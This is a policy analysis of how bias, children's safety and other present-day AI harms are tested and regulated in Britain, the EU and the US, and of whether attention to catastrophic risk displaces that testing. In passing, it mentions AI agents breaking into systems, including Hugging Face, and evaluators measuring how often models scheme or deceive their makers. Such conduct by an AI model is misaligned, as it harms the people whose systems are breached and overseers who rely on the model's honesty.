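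The repetition matters because a single ranking of near-identical CVs could come out in any order. Suppose each of four ethnic groups supplied two of the eight names. An unbiased model would put each group first in about 50 of 200 rankings, and chance would rarely move that count by more than 12. If one group came first 90 times, the evaluator could be confident that the names had affected the result.

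The models showed racial and gender bias, but not always in the same direction. One favoured Black candidates for a job in human resources and Asian candidates for a job in software engineering. It also tended to favour women for the human resources job and men for the engineering job. Averaging the results for the two jobs could have hidden much of this bias.

So a small team could find bias in general-purpose models without a developer's cooperation. It also released an open-source toolkit that others can use to test their own CV-sorting software. But the team tested invented applicants, and DSIT does not say whether any developer changed a model as a result.

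The other three projects examined more specialised systems. The Alan Turing Institute tested FinBERT, a model that judges whether financial news is positive or negative. The institute found no significant difference between FinBERT's results on samples from richer and poorer parts of the world, though the model performed inconsistently on real news. DSIT nevertheless concluded that all four projects had found some bias, which seems too strong for the FinBERT project.

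A team at King's College London used more than 10,000 patient records to examine a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest. The team found that the model did worse for people with short medical histories, including younger patients and emergency admissions. The training data also reflected hospitals' failure to identify cardiac arrest equally well in women and men.

The team redesigned the model and reported that it now performed steadily for patients with short records. Clinicians agreed with the redesigned model in about 90% of test cases, but this is weaker evidence of a repair than the steady performance. If doctors have tended to miss the condition in women, a model that also misses it could agree with them very often.

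The Open University tested software it had built itself, which helps tutors support more than 200,000 students, and found varying levels of gender and disability bias across its courses. Although this was a developer's own test, it had an advantage over most outsiders' work because the university could examine real students' results and ask tutors how they used the software's predictions.

The Challenge therefore achieved a good deal for its size, but it falls short as an answer to Birtwistle because it gave nobody a continuing duty to test. When an MP asked in November 2025 about standard tests for bias, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, said in a written answer that existing rules on data protection, competition and equality covered AI.

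In another written answer, the government cited the finished Challenge and said the AI Security Institute complemented it by assessing the safeguards on companies' models. The institute does assess safeguards, but it had given up its focus on bias. Finding that a model has a good filter against questions about weapons does not show how it ranks CVs for an employer.

### What British regulators can and cannot demand

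Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, concluded in September 2026 that regulators could not test AI systems before release or stop the release of a dangerous one. The committee also noted in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the AI Security Institute gets access to models only because developers agree to give it.

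The committee had taken evidence for a year, including ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. It objected in its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), that developers could pass legal liability to the organisations that used their models. Those organisations often have less money than the developers and are not in the best position to find faults in the models. A letting agent, for example, could face a discrimination claim over a model that its developer had never let the agent examine.

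The committee asked for an AI bill with duties at every stage from design to use, prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a single regulator with strong powers. It wanted the duties to vary by product, so a company selling a spelling checker would have much less to do than one selling software that helps decide who gets a job.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection, was less worried about the law. It told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. That is a serious reply on personal data, because the office can already demand information about how an organisation uses them, but it doesn't settle who should test a model for unfair advice.

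The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view about access in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), though it started from a concern with the safety and security of frontier models. It wrote that the AI Security Institute was not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access before release. Its list of ten gaps in British policy also included independent checks of safety claims and compensation for people harmed by AI. A legal right to see unreleased models would help evaluators of bias as well as evaluators of cyberattacks.

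Earlier plans for a British AI law might not have helped the first of these evaluators much. A witness told the UK Parliament that the government had said its promised bill was about "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to manage the effects of systems such as ChatGPT.

The government was due to answer the human rights committee by 14 November 2026. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained that the government had missed the deadline. In its eventual response, the government did not commit to an AI bill, a new oversight body or a legal footing for the AI Security Institute, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Ministers said they would keep the present framework under review.

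British regulators have still had some success with their existing powers. When Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority reminded companies that consumer law applied to such products, and Meta changed Muse's terms to make them fairer. The regulator probably did better here than a model evaluator could have, because test conversations would not have corrected an unfair contract.

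Ofcom, which regulates online platforms, has been checking whether services use "hash matching" to block illegal intimate images, including AI-made deepfakes. The software turns each known image into a digital fingerprint and looks for the same fingerprint in new uploads. Society for Computers & Law says several services have adopted it, including one of the most popular pornography sites, and Ofcom is investigating two companies it suspects of failing to comply.

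If the system works, it will spare many victims from seeing the same picture spread from site to site. But a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file until somebody finds the image and adds one. Ofcom's checks on platforms reduce the harm without showing how readily a particular image generator will produce such pictures. An evaluator could measure that before release, which would be a useful addition to Ofcom's checks.

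### The AI Act's high-risk uses

The EU's rules are more complete on paper. Besides its rules for general-purpose models, the AI Act has a set for "high-risk" systems, which include software for choosing job applicants, marking students and deciding who can borrow money. Companies that sell these systems must manage their risks, check training data for likely bias, keep technical records and let people oversee the results.

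These rules fit the argument that bias should be handled by audits of particular uses. They set no minimum number of deaths, and they also cover faults that are not specific to the most advanced models. A cheap program that unfairly rejects job applicants can count as high-risk even if it is not a frontier model.

But for most of the listed uses, the company selling the system may check its own compliance. The Act requires an outside body to check compliance mainly for some biometric systems, such as certain kinds of face recognition, and for products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside check under their own safety laws. Someone who builds a hiring tool on a frontier model would usually approve it without independent testing.

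Self-assessment has some value, because the company must keep records that a national authority can ask to see, and a false declaration would carry a legal risk that a voluntary promise does not. But the authority has to choose which of many companies to examine, and may get few complaints to guide it.

The list of uses can also leave gaps. It includes credit scoring but does not separately include private landlords' choice of tenants, so the tenant-screening tool that wrongly rejects 50,000 people might qualify only if it also judged their creditworthiness. Use-level audits also need a list, and the choice of entries can exclude a harm just as a severity floor can.

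None of these high-risk duties applied in December 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Existing discrimination and data-protection laws still apply. But taking bias off a frontier developer's list because the high-risk rules will cover it means relying on checks that companies do not yet have to make, and that most of them will eventually carry out themselves.

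### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is stronger on independent checking. Its strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Once a year, each company must pay an independent organisation to audit whether it has met its duties, and must give the auditors access to the data and premises they need. The company must publish the audit report, with confidential parts removed.

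These companies must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The term is broader in the Digital Services Act than in the AI Act, which requires a risk to be specific to a model's most advanced abilities. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. A developer that could leave discrimination out of its tests under the EU code might therefore have to include it in its risk assessment under the Digital Services Act.

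On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold, according to PPC Land (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) says that the company had four months to comply. The law firm Slaughter and May puts the deadline in January 2027, while PPC Land puts it at the end of December. Either way, the duties did not yet bind OpenAI in early December 2026.

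The first audit will take longer. Platforms that came under these rules in 2023 published their first audit reports in late 2024, and on a similar timetable nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission would read ChatGPT's before 2028. Much also depends on which parts of ChatGPT the Commission treats as a search engine. It could focus on answers to factual questions, or also examine the long personal conversations people have in the same window. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many such questions to be answered only once the Commission begins supervising the service.

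If the Commission takes the wider view, an auditor, unlike a charity, could use OpenAI's records to find out how often real teenagers receive dangerous advice and whether a change to the product reduced it.

The auditor's main task, though, is to judge whether OpenAI has met its legal duties. It might do that by testing the service, or it might conclude from documents and interviews that OpenAI used a reasonable method to assess its risks. The second kind of audit could be competent and still produce no new measurement of harm. OpenAI will also choose and pay the auditor, subject to rules on independence.

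Another limit is that yearly audits look back over a long period, while a company can add an image tool in a day. The social network X came under these rules in 2023, but yearly audits did not prevent its chatbot, Grok, from producing huge numbers of sexualised images. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features.

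A companion app with two million very attached European users would fall far below the threshold of 45 million users. A model that thousands of small firms use through their own software could also escape these rules, because they apply to the online service and not to the model behind it.

### Hiring tools in New York and Colorado

New York City has required independent bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, and its law is the best test of what critics of frontier evaluation might want elsewhere. An employer there may not use software that makes hiring decisions, or substantially helps to make them, unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates the pass rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. The employer must publish a summary of the audit.

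An evaluator could not calculate this ratio before release without knowing the employer's cut-off. An audit based on real applications supplies that information. However, the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, at least until somebody sued under ordinary discrimination law.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and for notices telling applicants about the software. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

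The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such software. Others could decide that their tool fell outside the definition because a manager had a role in the final choice, and the law did not require them to explain that decision to anyone. Wright and colleagues used the phrase "null compliance" because an outsider who found no audit on an employer's website could not tell which explanation was true.

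In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed how New York City's consumer protection department had enforced the law. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

The city relied heavily on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, operators sent three-quarters of them to the wrong place. Even a perfect helpline could have missed many cases, because rejected applicants may not know that software scored them.

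New York's experience is therefore strong evidence against letting employers decide whether they need a bias audit, but only weak evidence against the audits themselves. A city that kept a register of hiring software and checked a random sample of employers each year would at least know how many audits were missing. A published test of the underlying model would also help, because officials could start with the employers whose tools were most likely to be unfair.

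Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was broader. It required companies using AI for important decisions in housing, lending, education and health care, as well as employment, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. It would have covered the tenant-screening tool. But companies could carry out the required impact assessments themselves, so the act did not guarantee an independent test.

State legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they appear to have replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027 and relies more on notices, explanations and human review. Neither version can safely be counted as a working test regime. A right to human review may help an applicant who uses it to challenge an unfair decision, but it does not reveal a pattern across thousands of decisions.

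### Chatbots and children in the United States

State officials have asked for testing much closer to what the critics want. In December 2025 dozens of state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. The attorneys general wanted independent audits of the models. They also wanted academics and civil-society groups to be free to test systems before release, without retaliation, and to publish the results without the company's approval.

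METR's agreement with OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol gave it less freedom than that, since company staff had to approve its post. The attorneys general were thus asking for freer outside testing of a societal harm than a leading evaluator had obtained for severe ones. Their letter created no new duty, however. They can sue under consumer-protection law if they think a company has misled or endangered people, but a company would not break the law merely by declining to admit auditors.

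An earlier version of SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, would have required regular third-party audits of companies, but legislators dropped that requirement. The version in force since January 2026 requires companies to adopt a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, remind children that they are talking to a machine, and take steps to keep sexual material from them. People injured by a violation can sue.

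OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the charity that had found serious faults in ChatGPT's responses to distressed teenagers, agreed in January 2026 to support a Californian ballot proposal on children's use of AI. The proposal included independent safety audits. Their agreement suggests that a developer and one of its critics can accept the same kind of test, at least for children. They would be much less likely to agree so easily on a test for political bias or harm to newspapers.

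The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can compel companies to provide information, which charities cannot do. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers. The order was part of a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

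Such an inquiry can uncover tests that a company ran and never published, but it cannot improve a poor internal test, and the FTC did not order an outsider to repeat the work. If FTC staff learned, for example, that a developer checks single answers about self-harm but not conversations of a hundred messages, they would still need someone to test the longer conversations.

A lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general over the safety of children on Meta's services made some of the company's internal test results public. In February 2026 an expert witness for the state, Damon McCoy of New York University, told the court about tests that Meta had run on an unreleased chatbot product in June 2025. The product had failed in about two-thirds of cases about child sexual exploitation and in more than half of those about suicide and self-harm.

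Meta answered that the tests had worked, because it had not launched the product after seeing the results. That is a good reply to the suggestion that Meta ignored a known danger. It also shows that testing before release can prevent a societal harm, which is a reason to want such testing from other companies.

The case also shows how slowly litigation supplies evidence. The public learned of the results about eight months after Meta did, and only because a state had a case against the company and obtained its documents. A parent choosing between chatbots in the summer of 2025 could not have used the results. An outside evaluator working under an agreement to publish could have reported similar results sooner, but no law required Meta to give one access.

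### Harms that still have no tester

More regimes cover discrimination in hiring than any other societal harm in this dispute, and one city requires independent audits for it. Regulators, prosecutors and courts have recently given more attention to children's safety on chatbots. The gaps are larger when the harm affects an adult, falls outside a protected category, or spreads across society.

In the institute's own early demonstration, for example, the model gave less ambitious career advice to teenagers with poorer parents. British equality law protects people from discrimination based on age, sex, race and several other characteristics, but not parents' income. The teenagers would have little basis for a complaint even if they discovered the pattern, so handing responsibility for bias to the equality regulator would not get this bias tested.

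Emotional dependence among adults has no dedicated tester either. A consumer agency could act against a companion app that deceived its customers, and ChatGPT's auditors may eventually examine mental well-being. But no regime in the table below requires the maker of a small companion app to measure whether its adult users are giving up their friends.

Damage to public information could fall under the Digital Services Act, which covers public debate and the variety of the media. ChatGPT's first audits might therefore provide useful evidence about lost visits to news sites. These regimes don't require anyone to look for such evidence outside the EU or for services below the Act's threshold.

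None of the regimes in the table requires an independent test of how a model affects employment or pay, or an audit of conditions for the people who label its training data. Hiring rules cover who gets a job, not whether AI eliminates the job.

The table shows where each regime stood in December 2026. "Yes" in the fourth column means the law requires an independent tester or auditor, even if that person does not have to test the model itself.

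| Regime | Harm | Model or use examined | Independent tester required | In force in December 2026 | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British equality and data-protection law | Discrimination; loss of privacy | Mainly the use | No | Yes | Four grant-funded projects, most of which found bias; funding ended in March 2025 |
| British consumer law | Misleading or unfair products | The product and its terms | No | Yes | Meta changed the terms of Muse |
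| British online safety law | Illegal content, including intimate deepfakes | The platform | No | Yes | Several services adopted image matching |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Bias and other risks in listed uses | The system in its intended use | For a few kinds of system | No; from December 2027 and August 2028 | None yet |
| EU Digital Services Act | Harm to rights, public debate, children and well-being | The online service | Yes, every year | Yes for earlier platforms; ChatGPT's duties were about to begin | Audits of platforms since 2024; none of ChatGPT |
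| New York City's hiring law | Bias by sex, race and ethnicity | The hiring tool | Yes, every year | Yes | 18 audits found among 391 employers; weak enforcement |
| Colorado's AI Act | Discrimination in important decisions | The use | No | Apparently not; a narrower law is due in January 2027 | None yet |
| California's companion chatbot law | Suicide and self-harm; harm to children | The chatbot service | No | Yes | Too early to judge |
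| State attorneys general | Deception and danger to users, especially children | The product and company records | No; they asked for it in 2025 | Yes, through existing law | Meta's internal test results became public in court |
| FTC inquiry | Harm to children from companion chatbots | Companies' own tests and monitoring | No | Orders issued in September 2025 | Companies had to explain their testing to the agency |

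## Whether attention to catastrophe reduces attention to present harms

Some critics say that testing for societal harms has gaps because governments and companies focus on catastrophic risk. That focus could crowd out such tests in three ways.

Attention to catastrophic risk could reduce attention to present harms in three ways. Voters might stop caring about bias once they hear about extinction. Legislators might spend a session on bioweapons and have no time left for chatbots. Evaluators might put money and staff into cyberattack tests instead of bias tests. The effect on public concern is the easiest to study, but how evaluators use their money and staff matters most to how much testing gets done.

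### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

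Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation.

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
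| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only February's increase of 0.18 was clearly significant. The headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June.

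May's drop of 0.42 in perceived impact is the one result that favours the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The June experiment didn't replicate it. Judging by the reported p-value, the June estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a small drop is still possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely. The paper's title overstates the result a little, but the evidence against a large effect on opinion is fairly strong.

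This evidence is much less informative about budgets. A survey respondent can rate both bias and bioweapons nine out of ten, but an institute with 20 testers can't assign all of them to both. The participants also read only a few headlines, whereas officials may hear the same warnings for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the experiments weigh against a simple effect on individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

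Warnings of extinction may also move the public too little to draw much attention away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for campaign groups, tested messages about AI and found that those about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern. They say campaigns about existential risk had not kept people mobilised for long.

That was before September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that his resignation received orders of magnitude more media attention than that summer's break-ins by AI agents. They think this is because hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people, while extinction is easy to picture and frightening.

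Their observation supports the view that a dramatic prediction can attract more coverage than a documented event. But the agents' attack on Hugging Face was also the kind of event that people worried about catastrophe fear, so both stories were about severe danger. To show that the resignation displaced coverage of bias, someone would have to count stories about bias before and after it. Even a fall in coverage might be brief, and it wouldn't show that any evaluator had changed its plans.

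### Lawmakers' time and the distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the critics' case from articles, blog posts and interviews, and call it the Distraction Argument. It has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
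2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of catastrophe. They add that executives are prominent in the debate, but executives in other industries have also dominated policy, usually by playing risks down. Many academics and politicians without the same financial interest also signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

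Some researchers find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards future risks. In February 2024, Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. The episode shows that a developer will act on bias that embarrasses it. It is weaker evidence about testing, since Google acted after the pictures had become public.

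Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Later events support them. California's laws on catastrophic risk and companion chatbots both took effect in January 2026, so legislators evidently had time for both. Legislators did drop compulsory audits from the chatbot law, but there is no sign that their work on catastrophic risk was the reason.

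The second premise is that attention to one risk comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that concern about a very large risk can lead people to examine many ways it might arise, including through harms that exist now. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about present bias might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI might think this would do nothing to prevent a loss of control. They still conclude that claims of distraction are "largely unsupported".

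The paper makes a good case on legislation but doesn't address evaluators' budgets. A critic could concede all four effects and still argue that an institute with a fixed number of staff has to choose what to test. The paper appeared in January 2025, a month before the British institute dropped its focus on bias. Risto Uuk, one of its authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risk, though the arguments can be checked without relying on him.

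Some people concerned about catastrophic risk take the danger of distraction seriously. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini held fellowships at the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement on extinction. In 2023 they wrote in The Boston Globe that nobody should use talk of larger risks to divert attention from present harms. But they thought that work on one does not rule out work on the other, because both kinds of risk come from companies' incentives to put their own interests first. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) also recommends studying both kinds of risk together, partly to avoid inefficient specialisation.

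### Evaluators' money and staff

Evaluators don't generally publish what they spend on each risk domain, so outsiders can't tell whether money has moved from testing for bias to testing for bioweapons risks. The EU's testing contracts come closest to a public breakdown, with one of six lots for sociotechnical risks, but they show only one regulator's plan, not how that plan changed over time.

Grants to organisations that work on present harms are easier to trace. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, months after warnings of extinction became prominent, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, also received more per year from Ford in 2023 than in 2021.

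These grants make it unlikely that fear of extinction caused an immediate collapse in funding for such work. They don't rule out a slower effect, because a foundation may take many months to decide on a grant. The grants also paid for campaigning and research more generally, and a larger grant to a campaign group doesn't give bias testers access to OpenAI's models.

Whether cutting tests for catastrophic risk would free money for tests of present harms depends partly on who funds them. Anton Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, explains that many evaluators relied on funders concerned with AI safety because customers wouldn't pay for tests of distant dangers. If one of these funders stopped paying for bioweapons tests, it might spend the money on pandemic preparedness or on research into controlling AI. It would pay for bias tests only if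 it also cared about bias.

A government institute or a developer is more likely to have to choose between testing for catastrophic risks and testing for present harms, because the same budget could pay for either. Developers' time is also limited. If OpenAI will admit only four groups at a time, a group that tests for scheming may take a place that a group testing for bias could have had. This is where it seems most plausible that one kind of testing displaces the other, although there is no public record of OpenAI turning away a bias tester for this reason.

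Leicht also describes a reason for evaluators to neglect bias that doesn't depend on anyone fearing catastrophe. He argues that the media and developers both reward dramatic findings about what a model can do. Journalists and social media users like frightening results. Developers can benefit from them because a model that is good enough at hacking to worry people also looks like an impressive product. Developers can encourage such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to put in their own reports.

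He contrasts tests of capability (what a model can do) with tests of propensity (what it tends to do). A report that a model "could" deceive its makers makes almost as good a headline when the model does so in 1% of tests as when it does so in 50%. An evaluator who spends another month measuring the rate precisely may get little more attention.

Bias is mostly a propensity. Any model can recommend a career in diplomacy, but an evaluator needs to know how often it recommends one to richer and to poorer teenagers. If Leicht is right, evaluators would neglect bias, but they would also neglect careful measurement of how often models scheme, which is a catastrophic risk. They would take plenty of interest in persuasion, where a model can beat champion debaters. He gives no figures for any of this, so his argument is better as an account of evaluators' incentives than as evidence of how much those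 incentives have changed testing.

### What other explanations predict

One way to measure displacement would be to see what happens after a cut:

Displacement rate = extra spending on tests for societal harms / money cut from tests for catastrophic risk

If a government cut £10 million from tests for catastrophic risk and then spent £2 million more on tests for bias, the rate would be 20%, provided nothing else caused the increase. A rate near zero would suggest the two budgets are independent. If spending on bias also fell, the rate would be negative.

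Other explanations for the neglect of bias testing make different predictions.

| Explanation | Likely effect on bias testing of a cut in catastrophic-risk testing | What should increase bias testing |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | An increase | Any cut that frees shared money or staff |
| Political hostility | None, or a fall if the same politicians dislike both | A change of government policy |
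| Fear of liability | Little or none | Legal protection for companies that test and fix faults |
| Weak methods | Little at first | Research on better tests |
| Low commercial value | Little or none | Customers or regulators who demand results |

A developer may fear that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the record of a test that finds bias in a lawsuit. New Mexico's case against Meta showed that internal results can come out in court. But Meta had still run those tests, and developers also keep records of tests for weapons and cyberattack risks, though those records could be just as damaging after a disaster. Fear of lawsuits probably discourages companies from publishing results, or letting outsiders publish them, more than it discourages testing.

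Weak testing methods explain little of the neglect of bias, since outsiders have already published hundreds of results on it. They better explain the neglect of privacy and of the treatment of data workers. Low commercial value fits more of the evidence, including what Reuel and colleagues heard about business priorities in their interviews. Leicht similarly says that ordinary customer demand can support checks on a narrower set of risks close to a company's immediate commercial interests. An employer that had to publish its hiring results might pay to have the model it used in hiring tested for bias.

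### The American case

Political hostility is easiest to see in the United States. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent new instructions to scientists working with its AI Safety Institute. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias".

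That June the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The instruction covers only capabilities that may threaten national security. It leaves out bias, which is arguably also demonstrable, for example when a model ranks identical CVs differently by name.

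The hostility was more explicit in July, when the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guidance on managing AI risks. The same month, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It calls DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI" and objects to concepts including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, apparently the same Google fault that Swoboda and colleagues cite.

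The order doesn't prohibit tests for discrimination. Its definition of DEI includes "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", so a test showing that a model marks down women's CVs would reveal something the order is meant to prevent. The order also applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. But an agency can cancel a contract with a supplier that breaks the rules and charge the supplier for removing the model. A company that found its model gave worse answers about one ethnic group might retrain it and then worry that an official would call the correction ideological.

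The administration also wanted some tests for bias. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) put the order into effect that December. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that the memo directed suppliers to measure and disclose political bias in their models. A large customer can therefore give suppliers a commercial reason to test for one kind of bias while discouraging work on another. Lawfare objects that suppliers may evaluate themselves, so the memo doesn't guarantee an outside test even of political bias.

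If displacement were the main cause of the neglect, a retreat from "AI safety" should have left more room for fairness. NIST dropped both terms at once, which fits better with political hostility as the cause. This comparison is rough, because removing a phrase from a list of skills isn't the same as cutting a budget. Fortune (2025) discussed possible deep cuts to the American institute that February, but the institute survived under a new name and kept testing for severe dangers. Because that testing continued, the US case can't be used to measure the extent to which it displaces work on present harms.

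CAISI's later growth doesn't settle the question either. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the expansion as a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. NIST had removed fairness from the list of expected skills more than a year before these agreements, so the new attention to severe dangers can't explain the removal.

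The British decision of February 2025 is harder to interpret. The government ended the institute's work on bias and kept its work on weapons and cyberattack. This is what we would expect if attention to catastrophe displaced attention to present harms, but the government might also have made the same decision because it had come to see bias as politically awkward.
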